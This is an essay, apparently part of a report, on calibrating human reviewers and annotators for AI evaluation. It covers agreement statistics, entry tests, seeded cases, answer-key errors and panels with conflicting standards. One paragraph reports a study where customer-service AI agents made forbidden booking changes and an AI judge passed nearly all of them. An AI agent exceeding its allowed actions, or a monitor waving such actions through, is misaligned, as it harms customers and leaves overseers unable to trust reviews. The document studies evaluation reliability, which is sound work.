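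Agreement among annotators often rises after a workshop. In *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), five people labelled emotions in patients' speech. Their kappa rose from 0.09 on the first batch to 0.31 on the next, after they had discussed ambiguous cases. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators of supportive conversations went through four rounds of labelling and discussion. Their kappa fell from 0.50 to 0.43 after a change to the procedure, then rose to 0.64 and 0.67.

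Neither study had a comparison group that skipped the discussions, so practice or easier cases could explain some of the gain. Retesting people on cases they remember from the discussion would be even weaker evidence.

Passing a short entry test is weak evidence that a reviewer meets the standard. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, required annotators to match the answer key on at least 80% of a pilot round, which for one group had only 15 items. An annotator who would match the key 70% of the time in the long run has about a 30% chance of passing a 15-item test, and one who would match it 80% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing.

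A test can also be easier than the job. All 32 annotators for *Protection Is Not One Event* passed a 100-item test, with a median score of 97%. Two people who each score 97% can disagree on at most 6% of the items, but the annotators disagreed on 8% to 10% of the main decisions in the real work.

There is less evidence from content moderation. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters used a written four-level scale to judge suicide risk in posts. Each pair of raters disagreed on only two or three of 20 posts, and never by more than one level. They agreed far more than the psychiatrists did on chatbot answers after their 90-minute session, but judging a user's risk is a different task from judging a reply. Nobody tested the raters without the scale, and 20 posts is a very small sample.

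The clearest warning about answer keys comes from *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), a study of Chinese government policy. The researchers gave two new coders a training guide and 90 worked examples with written reasons, then tested them on 30 fresh pairs of policy documents. The coders had to decide whether the later document concerned the same policy as the earlier one and, if so, how it changed that policy.

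| Share of the 30 pairs with matching answers | Same policy or not | Full five-way label |
|---|---|---|
| The two coders with each other | 83% | 67% |
| First coder with the older answer key | 50% | 17% |
| Second coder with the older answer key | 53% | 13% |

These coders had learned a new rule about what counts as the same policy, but the people who wrote the key had followed an earlier, looser one. Chang and colleagues had also filled the test with pairs on which the two rules conflict, so scoring the coders against the key would make the training look like a failure. Because they report only the scores after training, the study can't show how much the training helped.

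### A calibration cycle for an AI review team

A team of 20 reviewers could combine the strongest parts of these designs. It would first take 400 cases from the queue and split them at random into two sets of 200, so that both sets are about equally hard.

1. Two reviewers judge each case in the first set blind, and write a one-sentence reason. Each reviewer also judges ten seeded cases, some harmful and some harmless.
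2. Small groups discuss the cases on which the two reviewers split. They first agree on what the response contains, then on what the rule implies. They also work through practice cases with known answers and written reasons.
3. The person responsible for the rules rewrites those that caused the remaining splits, and adds an example on each side of the line.
4. Reviewers judge the second set of 200 under the same blind conditions, with ten new seeded cases.
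5. Three months later, they repeat the test on fresh cases. The team looks separately at people who joined after the discussions.

The two groups of seeded cases may differ in difficulty, so half of the reviewers should get one group first and half the other. The practice cases in the second step must be different from the seeded cases. If possible, half of the team should start the discussions only after the retest. Any improvement that both halves show can't come from the training.

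Suppose reviewers disagree on 40 of the first 200 cases and 24 of the next 200. The disagreement rate has fallen from 20% to 12%, but the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 percentage points. Confirming a smaller fall, from 20% to 15%, would take about 900 double-reviewed cases in each round.

The cycle succeeds if disagreement clearly falls on new cases, reviewers make no more errors on the seeded ones, and both results hold three months later. Other combinations call for different responses:

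| Disagreement on new cases | Errors on seeded cases | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall or stay the same | Keep the new rule and check for drift |
| Falls | Rise | Withdraw the rule, because reviewers now share a mistake |
| Stays the same | Fall | Keep the training, and look for a dispute about standards |
| Stays the same | Stay the same | Try different training, or spend the time on second reviews |

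### Conformity and accuracy

The main objection to these methods is that reviewers may learn to agree with their colleagues rather than to be right. Suppose ten reviewers judge the same 100 cases, of which 20 are harmful. Nine of them flag the same ten harmful cases and miss the other ten, while the tenth reviewer flags all 20. The nine always agree with one another, but the tenth agrees with them on only 90% of cases. A manager who ranks reviewers by agreement would retrain the only fully accurate one. The simulation with radiologists suggested that pressing everyone towards the same flag rate has a similar flaw.

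An AI judge in Im (2026), *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, is an extreme example of consistency without accuracy. It reviewed conversations in which customer-service agents could change bookings and orders. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Yet it passed at least 10 of the 11 conversations in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change.

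Research teams sometimes drop annotators for disagreeing with the rest, as *DementiaBank-Emotion* did with one annotator. Removing the person who disagrees most will usually raise the agreement figure, whether or not that person was wrong. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) also allowed exclusion for low agreement, but the researchers checked the effect and found that restoring the one excluded annotator's 14 reviews moved the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

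Basing feedback on seeded cases and reasons best answers the objection. In the example above, seeded cases would show that the tenth reviewer catches everything and the other nine catch only half. Feedback to the nine should then cover what they overlooked and leave out everyone's flag rate.

Seeded cases work only if their answers are right. The safest ones have answers that anyone can check, such as code with a planted defect. Where an answer rests on someone's opinion, reviewers should be able to challenge it. Chang and colleagues rechecked 158 doubtful pairs in their answer key and changed 60 labels. Three of the relabelled pairs had been in a blind test, where both coders had already given the new answer independently.

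The Board of Veterans' Appeals took the objection further and declined even to study how consistently its judges decide. Its officials told GAO that it would be improper to force consistency on independent judges. GAO replied that a study wouldn't force consistency on anyone and could show where judges need training. GAO's argument is stronger because measuring disagreement doesn't commit anyone to removing it. GAO's recommendation to do the study was still open in March 2025.

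### When reviewers hold different standards

Seeded cases can't resolve a dispute about the rule itself. Reviewers don't always need to agree, for example when users decide what an assistant may buy with their own money. When reviewers acting for an organisation disagree about a rule, the organisation has three main options.

An accountable body can pick one standard. Congress created such a body for sentencing, a commission with seven voting members, at least three of them federal judges. People in similar situations then get similar treatment, and critics know whom to hold responsible. The reviewers may still dislike the result. In a 2010 survey, 75% of federal trial judges said that the advisory guidelines served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3% preferred the binding ones. A single standard suits decisions about suspending accounts and approving dangerous commands, where the outcome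 for the person affected shouldn't depend on a reviewer's philosophy. After adopting a single standard, the organisation has to relabel old cases or stop comparing them with new ones.

For evaluations of AI models, the organisation can instead report the result under each standard. Chang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a model they had trained on labels like the original ones. Against the original labels, the trained model had a kappa of 0.52 and GPT-5 had 0.26. On 117 pairs that one person relabelled under the stricter rule, the trained model scored 0.11 and GPT-5 again scored 0.26. Those pairs were also unusually contentious, so the rule may not explain the whole reversal. Even so, a reader who saw only one set of scores would have been too confident in the ranking. Reporting both results can't settle an individual case, because a command has to be either run or blocked.

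A third possibility is to mix the panel deliberately. Some peer-grading systems assign each piece of work one reviewer each from high-, middle- and low-skill groups. This evens out skill, though Paul and colleagues found few studies comparing it with random assignment. It is harder to mix reviewers who apply different standards. If half the reviewers follow a strict rule and half a lenient one, the outcome from a random panel still depends on chance when the rules conflict. Always using two strict members and one lenient member makes the outcome predictable, but only by adopting the strict rule without announcing it.

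A mixed panel is probably most useful for new kinds of incident that no rule covers yet. If its members write down their reasons separately before they vote, whoever drafts the rule will have a record of the arguments on each side.
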